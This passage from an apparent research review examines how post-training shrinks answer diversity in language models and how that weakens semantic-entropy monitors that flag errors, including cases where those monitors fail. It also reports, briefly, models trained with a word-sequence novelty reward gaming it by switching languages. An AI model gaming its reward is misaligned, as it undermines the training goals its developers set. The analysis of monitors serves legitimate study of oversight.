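| Qwen3-14B | Post-trained | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B (Zephyr) | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B (Zephyr) | SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu-3) | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu-3) | SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |
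| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Post-trained | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Post-trained | 1.0% | 7.87 |

Post-training made Qwen3-14B's answers much more uniform. On more than a quarter of the questions, all ten samples had the same meaning, so a monitor had no differences to measure. Across all 790 TruthfulQA questions, the rate was 40%.

Raising the temperature helped only a little. In a smaller test with five samples on each of 50 questions, the single-cluster rate fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. Liu's figures show that a higher temperature can't restore the base model's variety, though *Generative AI mode collapse*, an online essay, goes too far in calling temperature useless after post-training. Nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, made matters slightly worse, raising the rate on the 200 questions from 28.5% to 33.5%.

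The effect was large only in Qwen3-14B. The other four fully post-trained models had rates between 0.5% and 5.5%, so post-training does not by itself produce widespread collapse. Qwen's developers haven't released an SFT-only version, so it is impossible to say which stage was responsible.

There is little evidence for Liu's view that DPO is to blame. In the Zephyr lineage, the single-cluster rates correspond to zero, three and eight questions out of 200, and SFT reduced the average number of clusters about as much as DPO did (0.65 versus 0.62). In the Tulu-3 lineage, SFT reduced the average by 0.44 and the later stages raised it by 0.29. Only the last Tulu-3 model had a single-cluster question, and it had just one. That model went through both DPO and RLVR, so its results can't separate the effects of the two.

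In Zephyr, the one lineage where Liu measured both at every stage, token entropy fell further than semantic entropy. Average token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, which is 66% of the original. Semantic entropy fell from 2.170 nats to 1.897, or 87% of the original. These results don't fit Liu's argument that DPO destroys disagreement between answers while sparing much of the uncertainty within each answer.

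The relationship between token entropy and semantic diversity may change with training. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) regressed semantic diversity on token entropy and found a slope of 0.562 for base models and 2.059 for fine-tuned ones, so the same rise in token entropy went with a much larger rise in semantic diversity after fine-tuning. One plausible reading is that more of the token entropy in base models comes from variation in wording, while the uncertainty that remains after fine-tuning has more to do with content.

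### What a collapsed question does to the score

Questions whose ten answers all fall in one cluster have the same semantic entropy, so every comparison among them is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Liu's result of 0.500 on these questions therefore follows from the definition of AUROC.

The effect on the full set of questions depends on which answers collapse. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.80, and post-training then collapses some questions while leaving the ranking among the others unchanged:

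- If 40% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones collapse, the AUROC falls to 0.61.
- If 40% of right answers collapse and no wrong ones do, it rises to 0.88.
- If 40% of wrong answers collapse and no right ones do, it falls to 0.48.

A single-cluster rate alone therefore can't show whether a monitor has become worse. Liu recommends distrusting sampling-based monitors whenever the rate exceeds 5%, but a model that collapsed to a single cluster only on questions it got right would exceed that limit and still be easier to monitor.

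Even on the TruthfulQA questions where Qwen3-14B's answers varied, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.572. Collapse explains part of the poor performance. The choice of TruthfulQA probably explains much of the rest, since Nakkiran and colleagues did not expect even base models to be calibrated on it.

### How much of the collapse depends on the grouping?

Comparing pairs of characters is a crude way to judge meaning. Liu also tried entailment classifiers, as Kuhn and colleagues had done, and embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar texts. On the same 200 questions, Qwen3-14B's single-cluster rate was between 6% and 9% with three entailment classifiers, 28.5% with character pairs, and 71.5% with embeddings. On all 790 questions, it was 79% with embeddings. Mistral-7B-Instruct's rate was 1% with character pairs, but 78% with one embedding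 model and 92% with another on a subset of 50 questions.

Liu concludes that the character method understates the problem. But for questions whose answers embeddings had placed in a single cluster, an entailment classifier found that only 19% of answer pairs entailed each other in both directions. Liu reasonably objects that two long answers can make the same point with different supporting details and so fail a strict entailment test. The entailment test probably separates some answers that mean the same thing, and embeddings probably group some that don't, so the true rate could lie anywhere in a wide range.

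The two embedding models also disagreed about which questions had collapsed, with a correlation of just 0.033 between their cluster counts across the 50 questions. Liu takes this to mean that the two models reached the same conclusion independently. It is at least as likely that one or both models measure shared meaning poorly, although the correlation would be hard to estimate anyway when so few questions escape collapse.

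The threshold checks also have a problem. The main text reports that the single-cluster rate rises from 28% to 55% as the required overlap in character pairs goes from 0.3 to 0.5. That can't happen, because a stricter test can split clusters but never merge them. The appendix reports that the rate falls from 59% to 28.7% as the threshold goes from 0.2 to 0.6, which is at least the right direction.

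Answer length matters almost as much as the grouping method. On 50 questions, Qwen3-14B's single-cluster rate was 32% with a limit of 40 tokens, 10% with 100 and 8% with 200, while the average number of clusters rose from 3.0 to 8.3. (Liu counts five questions that stayed in one cluster at all three lengths, but 8% of 50 is four.) The short limit may have cut answers off before they diverged, and with the long one, answers that agreed on the main point may have been put in separate clusters because their details differed. Neither rate is obviously right, but a headline rate of 40% depends heavily on the 40-token limit.

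The base models raise the opposite worry, that answers vary too much for semantic entropy to detect errors. Qwen3-14B's base version averaged 9.26 clusters from ten answers, and its semantic entropy averaged 2.158 nats out of a possible 2.303. If nearly every question scores close to the maximum, the score does little to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Kuhn and colleagues' OPT model, by contrast, gave about twice as many distinct meanings when it was wrong as when it was right. Liu inspected some of the base model's answers and found them meaningful, but did not report how well their disagreement detected errors, so the study shows that Qwen3-14B lost variety but not whether that variety was useful.

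Better grouping of answers can substantially improve detection. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) replaced the test that decides whether two answers match, and the average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726 across 18 model and question-set pairs. Poor grouping could therefore explain some weak results that look like damage from post-training. However, larger entailment classifiers did not improve results on TruthfulQA in Liu's tests.

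### Does error detection get worse?

Huang and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, which Liu's study did not do. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the instruction-tuned ones. If this held generally, ordinary post-training would leave the method barely better than chance.

Their other results show a clear shift towards confident errors. They compared five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. High-confidence errors made up 0.2% to 0.5% of the base models' answers and 2.5% to 9.3% of the tuned models'. When the researchers drew ten more samples for each of the tuned models' high-confidence errors, 68.4% of those errors came out the same every time.

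That is not enough to explain an AUROC of 0.51. High-confidence errors were only 5% to 16% of all the tuned models' errors. Even if they all had zero entropy, the remaining errors could keep the AUROC well above chance. So either many less confident errors were also consistent across samples, or the figure comes from a narrower set of questions. The main text gives the two AUROC values but not the models or questions they cover, and it describes repeated sampling only for high-confidence errors. If the test used only answers with high token probabilities, we would expect repeated samples to mostly agree, whether the answers were right or wrong.

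Other measurements show that semantic entropy remains informative in many post-trained models. In the simplest of its four test settings, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.807 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.804 on Gemma-3-12B-Instruct and 0.767 on Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. In the hardest setting, the three scores were between 0.707 and 0.785. Farquhar and colleagues' average AUROC of 0.790 also came entirely from tuned models. Neither study includes base models for comparison, so post-training may still have lowered these scores.

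Part of the increase in confident errors also comes from the prompt format. Chat models normally take prompts in a template, a fixed layout of markers around the user's message. Huang and colleagues tested three tuned models both with the template and with the plain prompts they had given the base models. Mistral-7B made 63 high-confidence errors as a base model, 864 after tuning with a plain prompt, and 1,630 after tuning with the template. The corresponding counts were 18, 108 and 637 for Llama-3-8B, and 92, 378 and 924 for Qwen3-8B.

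In the paper's own counts, dropping the template removed about half of the increase for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. This suggests that changes in the models' weights did not cause most of the increase, although the paper says they did. The weights still matter, since the tuned models made between 4 and 14 times as many high-confidence errors as the base models on the same plain prompts. A monitor's performance may therefore depend on how the operator formats the question as well as on how the developer trained the model.

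A low single-cluster rate does not guarantee good calibration either. Zephyr, the DPO version that Nakkiran and colleagues found to be markedly miscalibrated, had a rate of only 4% in Liu's test. The two results are compatible because the single-cluster rate counts only the most extreme cases, in which every sample agrees. Suppose a model's leading answer is right 40% of the time on some group of questions, and post-training raises the share of samples that give it from 40% to 65%. The model is now overconfident by 25 percentage points, but ten samples will all agree in only about 1% of runs.

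Mistral-7B may be another example. Liu found a single-cluster rate of 1% for its instruction-tuned version, meaning its answers varied on almost every question. Huang and colleagues found that its ECE rose from 0.097 in the base model to 0.378 after tuning, though the comparison is loose because they used different questions and computed confidence from token probabilities. A user who reads agreement as a probability could still be badly misled by such a model.

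### RLVR can settle answers while tokens stay uncertain

RLVR also concentrates a model's output. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes "entropy collapse", in which token entropy falls very low during training. This happens mainly because training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage, roughly those in attempts that earned more reward than expected. The paper also found that models with more severe collapse were more miscalibrated.

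Much of the drop in entropy happens early. According to *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), accuracy climbs quickly and entropy falls in the first stage of RLVR, with the fall in entropy mostly in tokens that have little to do with the task. In the later, flatter stage, more than 99% of token probabilities change by less than 0.06 after an update.

Not every run ends with low token entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) tracked the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy as the base version of Qwen3-14B went through RLVR. At the end of training, more than 86% of this group was the same as in the base model. Tokens that started with high entropy tended to end with higher entropy.

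For a monitor, the entropy of the final answers matters more, and in mathematics this is close to semantic entropy. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, drew 32 responses to each question from several mathematics benchmarks, before and after RLVR. Answer entropy fell in every comparison, while token entropy went either way:

- ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 0.44 to 0.52 in token entropy and from 1.30 to 0.66 in answer entropy. Its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%.
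- DAPO-32B went from 0.18 to 0.29 in token entropy and from 1.61 to 0.61 in answer entropy. Its accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3%.
- Skywork and two AceReason models fell on both measures.

A model can spread its probability across several methods, or several wordings of the next step, and still reach the same number whichever it samples. Token entropy therefore poorly predicts whether sampled final answers will differ.

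Some of the fall in answer entropy is desirable for a monitor, since a more accurate model should give the same right answer more often. The fall is worrying on questions that remain too hard for the model. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) drew 256 responses per question from two small Qwen2.5 models and sorted the questions by difficulty. RLVR lowered answer entropy at every level, including on questions that the base model almost never got right, where the trained model's responses often converged on a wrong answer. Training could turn confabulations into consistent errors in this way, although hard questions might still produce more disagreement than easy ones.

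Wu and colleagues also found that RLVR models stop producing some right answers altogether. Given at least a thousand attempts per question, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. A monitor's ten samples would rarely have included such unlikely answers even before RLVR, so losing them should make little difference to the monitor.

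DAPO-32B, with 32 billion parameters, is the largest model in any of these before-and-after comparisons. Developers of the leading commercial models generally don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't measure the change in the systems most people use.

### Is RLHF the cause of mode collapse?

"Mode collapse" commonly refers to a model's tendency to produce the same few outputs repeatedly. *Generative AI mode collapse* attributes it to preference training and instruction-tuning, and many users reached the same conclusion when chatbots kept writing rhyming poems after being asked not to.

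Early evidence from two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models suggested that RLHF was not uniquely responsible for mode collapse. In a well-known example, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number between 0 and 100. OpenAI later revealed that it had trained this model by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, not by RLHF as many people had assumed. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF and did not strongly favour 97. On a handful of similar prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

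A few random-number prompts can't settle how post-training affects semantic entropy. Next-token entropy can also miss the kind of collapse that matters most, because a model may have many ways to continue each sentence of a story and still end every story with a wedding.

Sceptics also argued from theory that RLHF should preserve some of the reference model's entropy because it penalises departures from that model, while SFT normally has no such penalty. Slocum and colleagues' formula shows why the penalty offers less protection than it seems to: training multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds once at β = 1, but ten times at β = 0.1. The sceptics were right, however, that SFT can narrow a model too. Cross-entropy training reproduces the variety in its examples, so examples from a narrow source produce a narrow model.

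Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released every stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, across 15 tasks that ranged from mathematics to fiction, and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. As a share of the base model's diversity, the changes were:

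| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two other models. It lost most of its diversity during SFT, which left DPO with little to remove. The Instruct version used a broader mix of sources and lost much more during DPO. A third group of models went straight to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but their accuracy on GSM8K was 50% to 61%, compared with 93% for Think.

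These results are hard to attribute to a single method. Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the training data, which fits the theory of SFT well. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the developers built the Instruct model from the Think model after SFT. Instruct's 38% loss therefore partly reflects a recovery from the earlier 62% loss.

Wording became more varied while meaning narrowed. On short-story prompts, a measure of varied vocabulary and phrasing rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A monitor that measured only wording would have rated the trained model as more varied.

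A model can also lose diversity because it makes fewer mistakes. To estimate how much of the loss this explains, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again on correct outputs alone. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so most of it came from a reduction in varied wrong programs. On mathematics, between 57% and 64% remained. This isolates the loss of diversity among correct answers, but it doesn't show whether a model replaced its varied errors with correct answers or with one repeated error.

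Think lost 79% of its diversity on TruthfulQA, one of the largest drops on any task. For every model in the study, a majority vote over 16 answers was less accurate on this benchmark than the model's single most likely answer, because the samples often converged on the misconception that the question was designed to test.

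## How do training methods add diversity, and what should that do to the signal?

Several newer training objectives are designed to restore the variety that ordinary post-training removes. Their developers mostly wanted more original stories, a wider range of opinions or more approaches to hard problems. None of them tested a sampling-based monitor on the resulting models, so we have to infer the effect on the uncertainty signal from what each objective rewards.

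### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues, who traced the loss of diversity to the penalty in preference training, also proposed a remedy. The penalty is a difference between two terms:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is large when the model in training, π, often writes texts that are improbable under the reference model. H(π) is the entropy of π itself. RLHF and DPO give both terms the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives the entropy a weight of its own, α, and maximises

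E[r(y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref).

The best policy for this objective is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × e^(r(y)/α).

This is the best DPO policy with every probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled. SPL therefore acts like a temperature of α/β applied to whole texts. Setting α equal to β gives back ordinary DPO. SPL can also train directly on preference pairs, with the loss

−log σ(α log [π(y)/π(y′)] − β log [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)]),

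where y is the preferred answer, y′ is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function.

The extra variety can be small. In the earlier case, where 80% of raters prefer one answer, β is 0.1 and the reference model is neutral, DPO's optimum favours the majority's answer by about a million to one. At a sequence temperature of 2, the odds are still 1,024 to 1. The model matches the raters' 80/20 split only at α = 1, a sequence temperature of 10. Slocum and colleagues call such a policy well calibrated, but they mean calibrated to preferences, so if 80% of raters wrongly preferred "Toronto", the policy would say "Toronto" 80% of the time.

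In practice, SPL worked best between these extremes. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some sharpening filters out noise in the ratings. In one of their training sets, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably random.

Ordinary temperature is applied to one token at a time, so it can change which whole answers are most likely. A sequence temperature flattens the differences in probability between whole answers but never reverses their order. Suppose a model starts 70% of its answers with one token and then picks evenly among four endings. It starts the other 30% with a different token and then picks between two endings, 55 to 45. Each answer in the first group has a probability of 17.5%, and the most likely answer in the second group has 16.5%. At a token temperature of 2, the 17.5% answers fall to 15.1% and the 16.5% answer rises to 20.8%.

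Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and with SPL, then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 chat prompts. SPL offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a raised token temperature on all nine pairs of measures they tested. At a token temperature of 1.4, the DPO model's stories contained strings of nonsense, while SPL stories at a sequence temperature of 2 stayed mostly readable.

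The results on school mathematics matter more for monitoring. On hard GSM8K problems, SPL at a sequence temperature of 1.1 solved the problem at least once in 128 attempts 58.3% of the time, compared with 48.8% for DPO. But on easy problems, the success rate of a single attempt fell from 34.2% to 24.3%, so the added variety included new mistakes on problems the model could often solve.

The SPL experiments also came closest to testing uncertainty. A Mistral-7B model answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with instructions to begin with the letter of its answer. Its confidence was the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescaled to sum to one. DPO made calibration clearly worse than in the SFT model it started from. Training at higher sequence temperatures reduced calibration error, eventually to below the SFT model's level, with accuracy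 similar to DPO's.

This is good evidence that SPL reduces overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, but weak evidence about semantic entropy. The answer is a single letter, so the test involved no repeated sampling or grouping by meaning. For a one-token answer, sequence temperature and token temperature are nearly the same, and Slocum and colleagues note that ordinary temperature scaling works well there. Flattening the distribution can also remove overconfidence without making wrong answers easier to tell from right ones.

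### Rewarding rare answers that are good

SPL adds entropy without regard to what varies. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, instead changed which pairs of answers the model learns from. Their method, DivPO, builds each training pair in four steps:

1. Sample a pool of answers to a prompt from the model.
2. Score every answer with a reward model.
3. Put answers close to the highest score in a "chosen" set and answers close to the lowest score in a "rejected" set. A parameter ρ sets how close, as a percentage of the range of scores.
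4. Take the most unusual answer in the chosen set and the most typical one in the rejected set.

The model then trains on the pair with the standard DPO loss. At ρ = 0, the pair is the best and worst answers. At larger values, the model learns to prefer rare good answers to common bad ones. The researchers tried three definitions of rarity: low probability under the model, infrequent words, and the judgement of another language model.

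"Diverse Preference Optimization" first tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by asking it to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Across 10,000 of its outputs, an average of 24.1% of the valid names, cities and occupations were unique. This fell to 8.5% after training with a version of DPO that samples fresh answers during training, and rose to 54.1% with the matching version of DivPO. The paper's abstract reports this as 45.6% more diversity than DPO, but the difference is 45.6 percentage points, and DivPO's share of unique answers was more than six times DPO's. When the task was to list five keywords for a story, DivPO was 74.6% more diverse than DPO, but its quality was 6.4% lower.

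The effect on factual questions would depend on the reward model. On a question about Canada's capital, if the reward model reliably scored "Ottawa" above "Toronto", a model that usually said "Toronto" would learn to avoid its most common error, which is the kind that repeated sampling misses. If the reward model gave both cities similar scores, training could favor the rarer answer because it was rare, and a model that knew the capital would then learn to sometimes name the wrong city. An answer can also count as rare because of unusual phrasing, especially when the method measures rarity by the probability of the text.

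Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put diversity into the reward itself. Their method, DARLING, builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A classifier decides which answers in the group mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it:

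Div(yᵢ) = (number of other answers with a different meaning) / (n − 1).

With four jokes, two of which rely on the same pun, those two score 2/3 and the others score 1. The reward for each answer is

r(yᵢ) × Div(yᵢ),

with the diversity score normalised to lie between 0 and 1. Because the two factors multiply, a worthless answer earns nothing however original it is.

NoveltyBench measures how many different answers a model gives to open-ended prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 5.28 distinct answers before training. GRPO reduced this to 2.08, while DARLING raised it to 5.49 and also won more head-to-head comparisons on quality. For two Qwen3 base models trained on competition mathematics, DARLING beat GRPO by 3.5 and 1.9 percentage points on single attempts, and by 7.6 and 10.2 points when only one of 128 attempts had to succeed.

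Basing the reward on meaning was important. When the reward was for unusual four-word sequences instead, the mathematics models learned to collect it by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty.

DARLING's effect on a factual question would depend heavily on whether the reward can verify the answer. Suppose seven of eight answers are "Ottawa" and one is "Toronto", and a reward model scores them 1 and 0.5. Each "Ottawa" differs from only one of the seven other answers, so it receives 1 × 1/7, or 0.14. "Toronto" differs from all seven and receives 0.5. Training would make "Toronto" more common until both answers received the same reward, which happens when the model answers "Ottawa" two-thirds of the time. Its samples would then disagree more often, even though it usually answered correctly before training. This calculation ignores the KL penalty and any further rescaling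 of the diversity score.

An automatic check prevents this by giving "Toronto" a reward of zero. DARLING uses such a check in mathematics, so wrong answers earn nothing however much they vary. Its mathematics classifier also counts two solutions as different if they use different strategies, even when they reach the same result. The model can therefore earn its diversity reward by varying its method, which doesn't affect a monitor that compares final answers. But neither version of DARLING rewards a model for varying its answers when it doesn't know the right one.

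### Maximum entropy at a fixed quality

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, start from a different problem: among all policies whose average reward is at least as high as that of RLHF, find the one with the most entropy. The solution to their method, QEMPO, is

π(y) = e^(λ r(y)) / Z,

where λ is as large as the quality requirement makes necessary, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The reference model has disappeared from the formula. Two answers with the same reward get the same probability, even if the model started out giving one of them 99% of the time. At this optimum, nothing remains of what the model knew beforehand except what the reward happens to capture. Brief training will not get that far, but it pulls in that direction.

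A variant, QEMPO-KL, also limits the distance from the reference model. Its solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(λ₂/(λ₂+1)) × e^(λ₁ r(y)/(λ₂+1)),

where λ₁ and λ₂ depend on how tightly the quality and distance constraints bind. Pan and colleagues present this as distinct from SPL, but setting α = (λ₂+1)/λ₁ and β = λ₂/λ₁ turns one formula into the other. The same substitution makes the two losses for preference pairs identical. With the values they used in their main experiments, QEMPO-KL is SPL at a sequence temperature of 1.4, and plain QEMPO is SPL with β set to zero.

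On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Pan and colleagues' SPL baseline was less diverse than standard preference training (37.2 against 38.0 on an average of three diversity scores), and its quality fell from 7.67 to 6.71 out of 10. They attribute this to SPL's separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy. But QEMPO-KL also has separate weights, and it reached a diversity of 39.7 and a quality of 7.31 on the same model, so the values chosen for SPL's weights are a more likely cause.

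Plain QEMPO made modest gains over standard preference training on each of four Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Average diversity was 1.2 to 2.5 points higher, and quality was slightly higher.

Pan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with the version of QEMPO that generates fresh answers during training. Entropy grew out of control and the reward collapsed, because the model could improve its objective by becoming more random even on problems where it received no reward. They fixed this by removing the entropy term whenever a problem's sampled answers contained errors. Training therefore encourages variety only on problems that the model already solves, which is the reverse of what would help detect errors. The harm may be limited in mathematics, because correct solutions can use different methods and reach the same final answer.

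More recent work applies the same principle to agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) restore an agent to the middle of a successful attempt, try other actions from that point, and record which of them also lead to success. They then train the agent to prefer successful actions to failed ones. Among successful actions, the training target is the reference model's probabilities raised to the power 0.5, which amounts to a sequence temperature of 2. On navigation, puzzle and shopping tasks, the trained agent succeeded more often, and in more different ways, than agents trained with DPO or adapted versions of DivPO. An agent trained this way may choose different actions from one run to the next simply because it has learned several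 that lead to success.

### Three kinds of variety

These methods affect a monitor differently depending on what they cause to vary and on which questions. A model can vary only the wording of its answers, vary their meaning on every question, or vary their meaning only on questions it lacks the knowledge to answer.

Varied wording raises token entropy but should leave semantic entropy unchanged. In practice, it gives the monitor more chances to make mistakes when grouping answers by meaning, since any reasonable method would keep ten identical copies of "Ottawa" together but might separate paraphrases. Suppose a model gives ten correct paraphrases and the monitor wrongly splits them into groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1. The semantic entropy is then 0.7 × 0.51 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.32, or 1.36 bits, when it should be zero.

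An error of that size is enough to set off an alarm. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a system that passes a question from a small model to a larger one if the semantic entropy of the small model's answers exceeds 1.343 bits. With five samples, a split of 3, 1 and 1 or anything more varied exceeds that threshold. The system answers multiple-choice questions, which leave little room for paraphrase, but the same threshold applied to free text would flag the ten correct answers. Grouping errors are also common outside simple trivia. DARLING's classifier for general prompts agreed with human judgements on only 78% of a small test set.

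Even so, training on paraphrases may change more than wording, and Li, Dai and Li use it deliberately to make errors easier to detect.

A higher sequence temperature produces roughly this effect of variety in meaning on every question. The following table shows the effect of a sequence temperature of 2 on four questions, assuming for simplicity that each meaning has a single wording. Each probability becomes its square root, and the results are rescaled to sum to one.

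| Question | Probabilities of the answers | Semantic entropy before | Semantic entropy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known answer, one rival | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Known answer, two rivals | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.92 bits | 1.39 bits |
| Confabulation | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.57 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Fully consistent error | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The probabilities of the known answer with one rival become 0.75 and 0.25, so its entropy rises by a third of a bit. The confabulation's entropy barely changes because it was already close to the maximum for three meanings, which is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The gap between the confabulation and the known answer with one rival shrinks from 1.10 bits to 0.77, and the gap between the confabulation and the known answer with two rivals shrinks from 0.65 bits to 0.19.

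If a model gives a wrong answer with probability one, its samples all agree at any temperature, since one raised to any power is still one. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the cases with full agreement were wrong. Real models rarely reach a probability of exactly one, so flattening the distribution can expose some errors that look fully consistent. If a model wrongly says "Toronto" 99.9% of the time, ten samples all agree in 99% of runs. At a sequence temperature of 2, they all agree in 73%. But agreement falls by just as much for a right answer that the model gives 99.9% of the time.

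Variety would be far more useful if it appeared only where the model lacks knowledge. If training turned ten answers of "Toronto" into a mixture of guesses but left "Ottawa" alone on questions the model knew, wrong answers would get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. Training for this requires some way to tell what the model knows, and none of the methods above includes one. DARLING and QEMPO use correctness to favor variety among correct answers.

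### Does flattening preserve the ranking?

A smaller gap does not necessarily lower AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. In the table, the confabulation still scores above both known answers after flattening. Sampling noise rarely reverses that order for the known answer with one rival, because two meanings can score at most one bit. Ten samples of the confabulation score that low in about 7% of runs before flattening and 6% after. But where the gap is 0.19 bits, ten samples would often put the two questions in the wrong order.

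Flattening can also reverse the order of the true entropies, not just of their estimates. Suppose a model gives the right answer 90% of the time and ten different wrong answers 1% of the time each. The semantic entropy is 0.80 bits, below the confabulation's 1.57. At a sequence temperature of 2, the right answer falls to 49% and each wrong one rises to 5%. This raises the entropy to 2.70 bits, while the confabulation's rises only to 1.58, so a monitor would now rate the known answer as more suspect.

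Now suppose the ten rare texts are ten wordings of the same wrong answer. The right answer is still the most probable text, as Slocum and colleagues' theory predicts, but the wrong meaning has overtaken the right one with a combined probability of 51%. A monitor depends on the order of meanings, which sequence temperature can change even though it preserves the order of texts.

The closest experimental evidence comes from raising the sampling temperature, which also flattens probabilities regardless of what the model knows. A higher temperature can help or hurt error detection. Simhi and colleagues found fewer high-certainty errors in Mistral models at a temperature of 1 than at 0.5, which suggests that extra randomness exposes some of these errors, but Kuhn and colleagues detected errors best at 0.5. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via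 Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that optimising the temperature separated right answers from wrong ones better than fixing it at 0.5 or 1.0.

These results are compatible if the best amount of flattening depends on how sharp the model already is. A very sharp model gives many questions an uncertainty score of zero, and some extra randomness breaks those ties. Adding more randomness than that mostly creates disagreement on questions the model can answer. A diversity-promoting objective could therefore improve a monitor for a heavily sharpened model and damage one for a model whose answers already vary.

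The table may also be too pessimistic, since real confabulations often have more than three possible answers and so can spread out more. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that on easy and medium questions, correct reasoning had higher token entropy than wrong reasoning at low temperatures. The entropy of wrong reasoning rose much faster with temperature, so it was the higher of the two at high temperatures. On hard questions, correct reasoning did not reliably have lower entropy. The paper measured tokens within a chain of reasoning, so its results show only that flattening can affect correct and wrong outputs unequally.

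### Why an old threshold stops working

A monitor's operator usually has to pick a threshold, which depends on the actual scores. Suppose three right answers have semantic entropies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 bits, and two wrong ones have 1.3 and 1.5. A threshold of one bit separates them. If diversity training adds 0.6 bits to every score, the right answers move to 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4 and the wrong ones to 1.9 and 2.1. The AUROC is still 1, but the old threshold now flags two of the three right answers.

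For the known answer with two rivals, semantic entropy rises from 0.92 to 1.39 bits, above the 1.343-bit threshold that *Do small language models know what they don't know?* uses. Every such question would go to the larger model, even though the small model still gives the right answer more often than any other answer.

The remedy is to choose the threshold again after each round of training, using questions with known answers. Li, Dai and Li, whose training raises semantic entropy on both right and wrong answers, report missed errors at the threshold that lets 80% of right answers through. Comparing two models this way shows whether semantic entropy has become better at ranking wrong answers above right ones, but an operator who kept the old threshold would not see the same benefit. If post-training instead makes a model's answers more uniform, the scores fall and a threshold set on the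 earlier model lets more errors through.

If training has mixed up the order of the scores, changing the threshold can't help. A developer checking whether diversity training has harmed a monitor therefore needs both the AUROC and the false alarm rate at the current threshold.

### Questions with many valid answers

When a question has many good answers, samples can disagree without any of them being wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a single suggestion for where to buy a leather wallet. All four samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct were Amazon. After training with DARLING, they were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy. If the answers are grouped by shop, the semantic entropy rises from 0 to 1.5 bits, out of a possible 2, but nothing suggests that the model has become less reliable.

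The two Bellroy answers gave different reasons, and Li, Zhang and colleagues count them as meaningfully distinct. A monitor that did the same would report the full 2 bits. Whether two answers "mean the same" depends on what the user needs to know, so a definition that suits creative writing can be too fine for checking facts.

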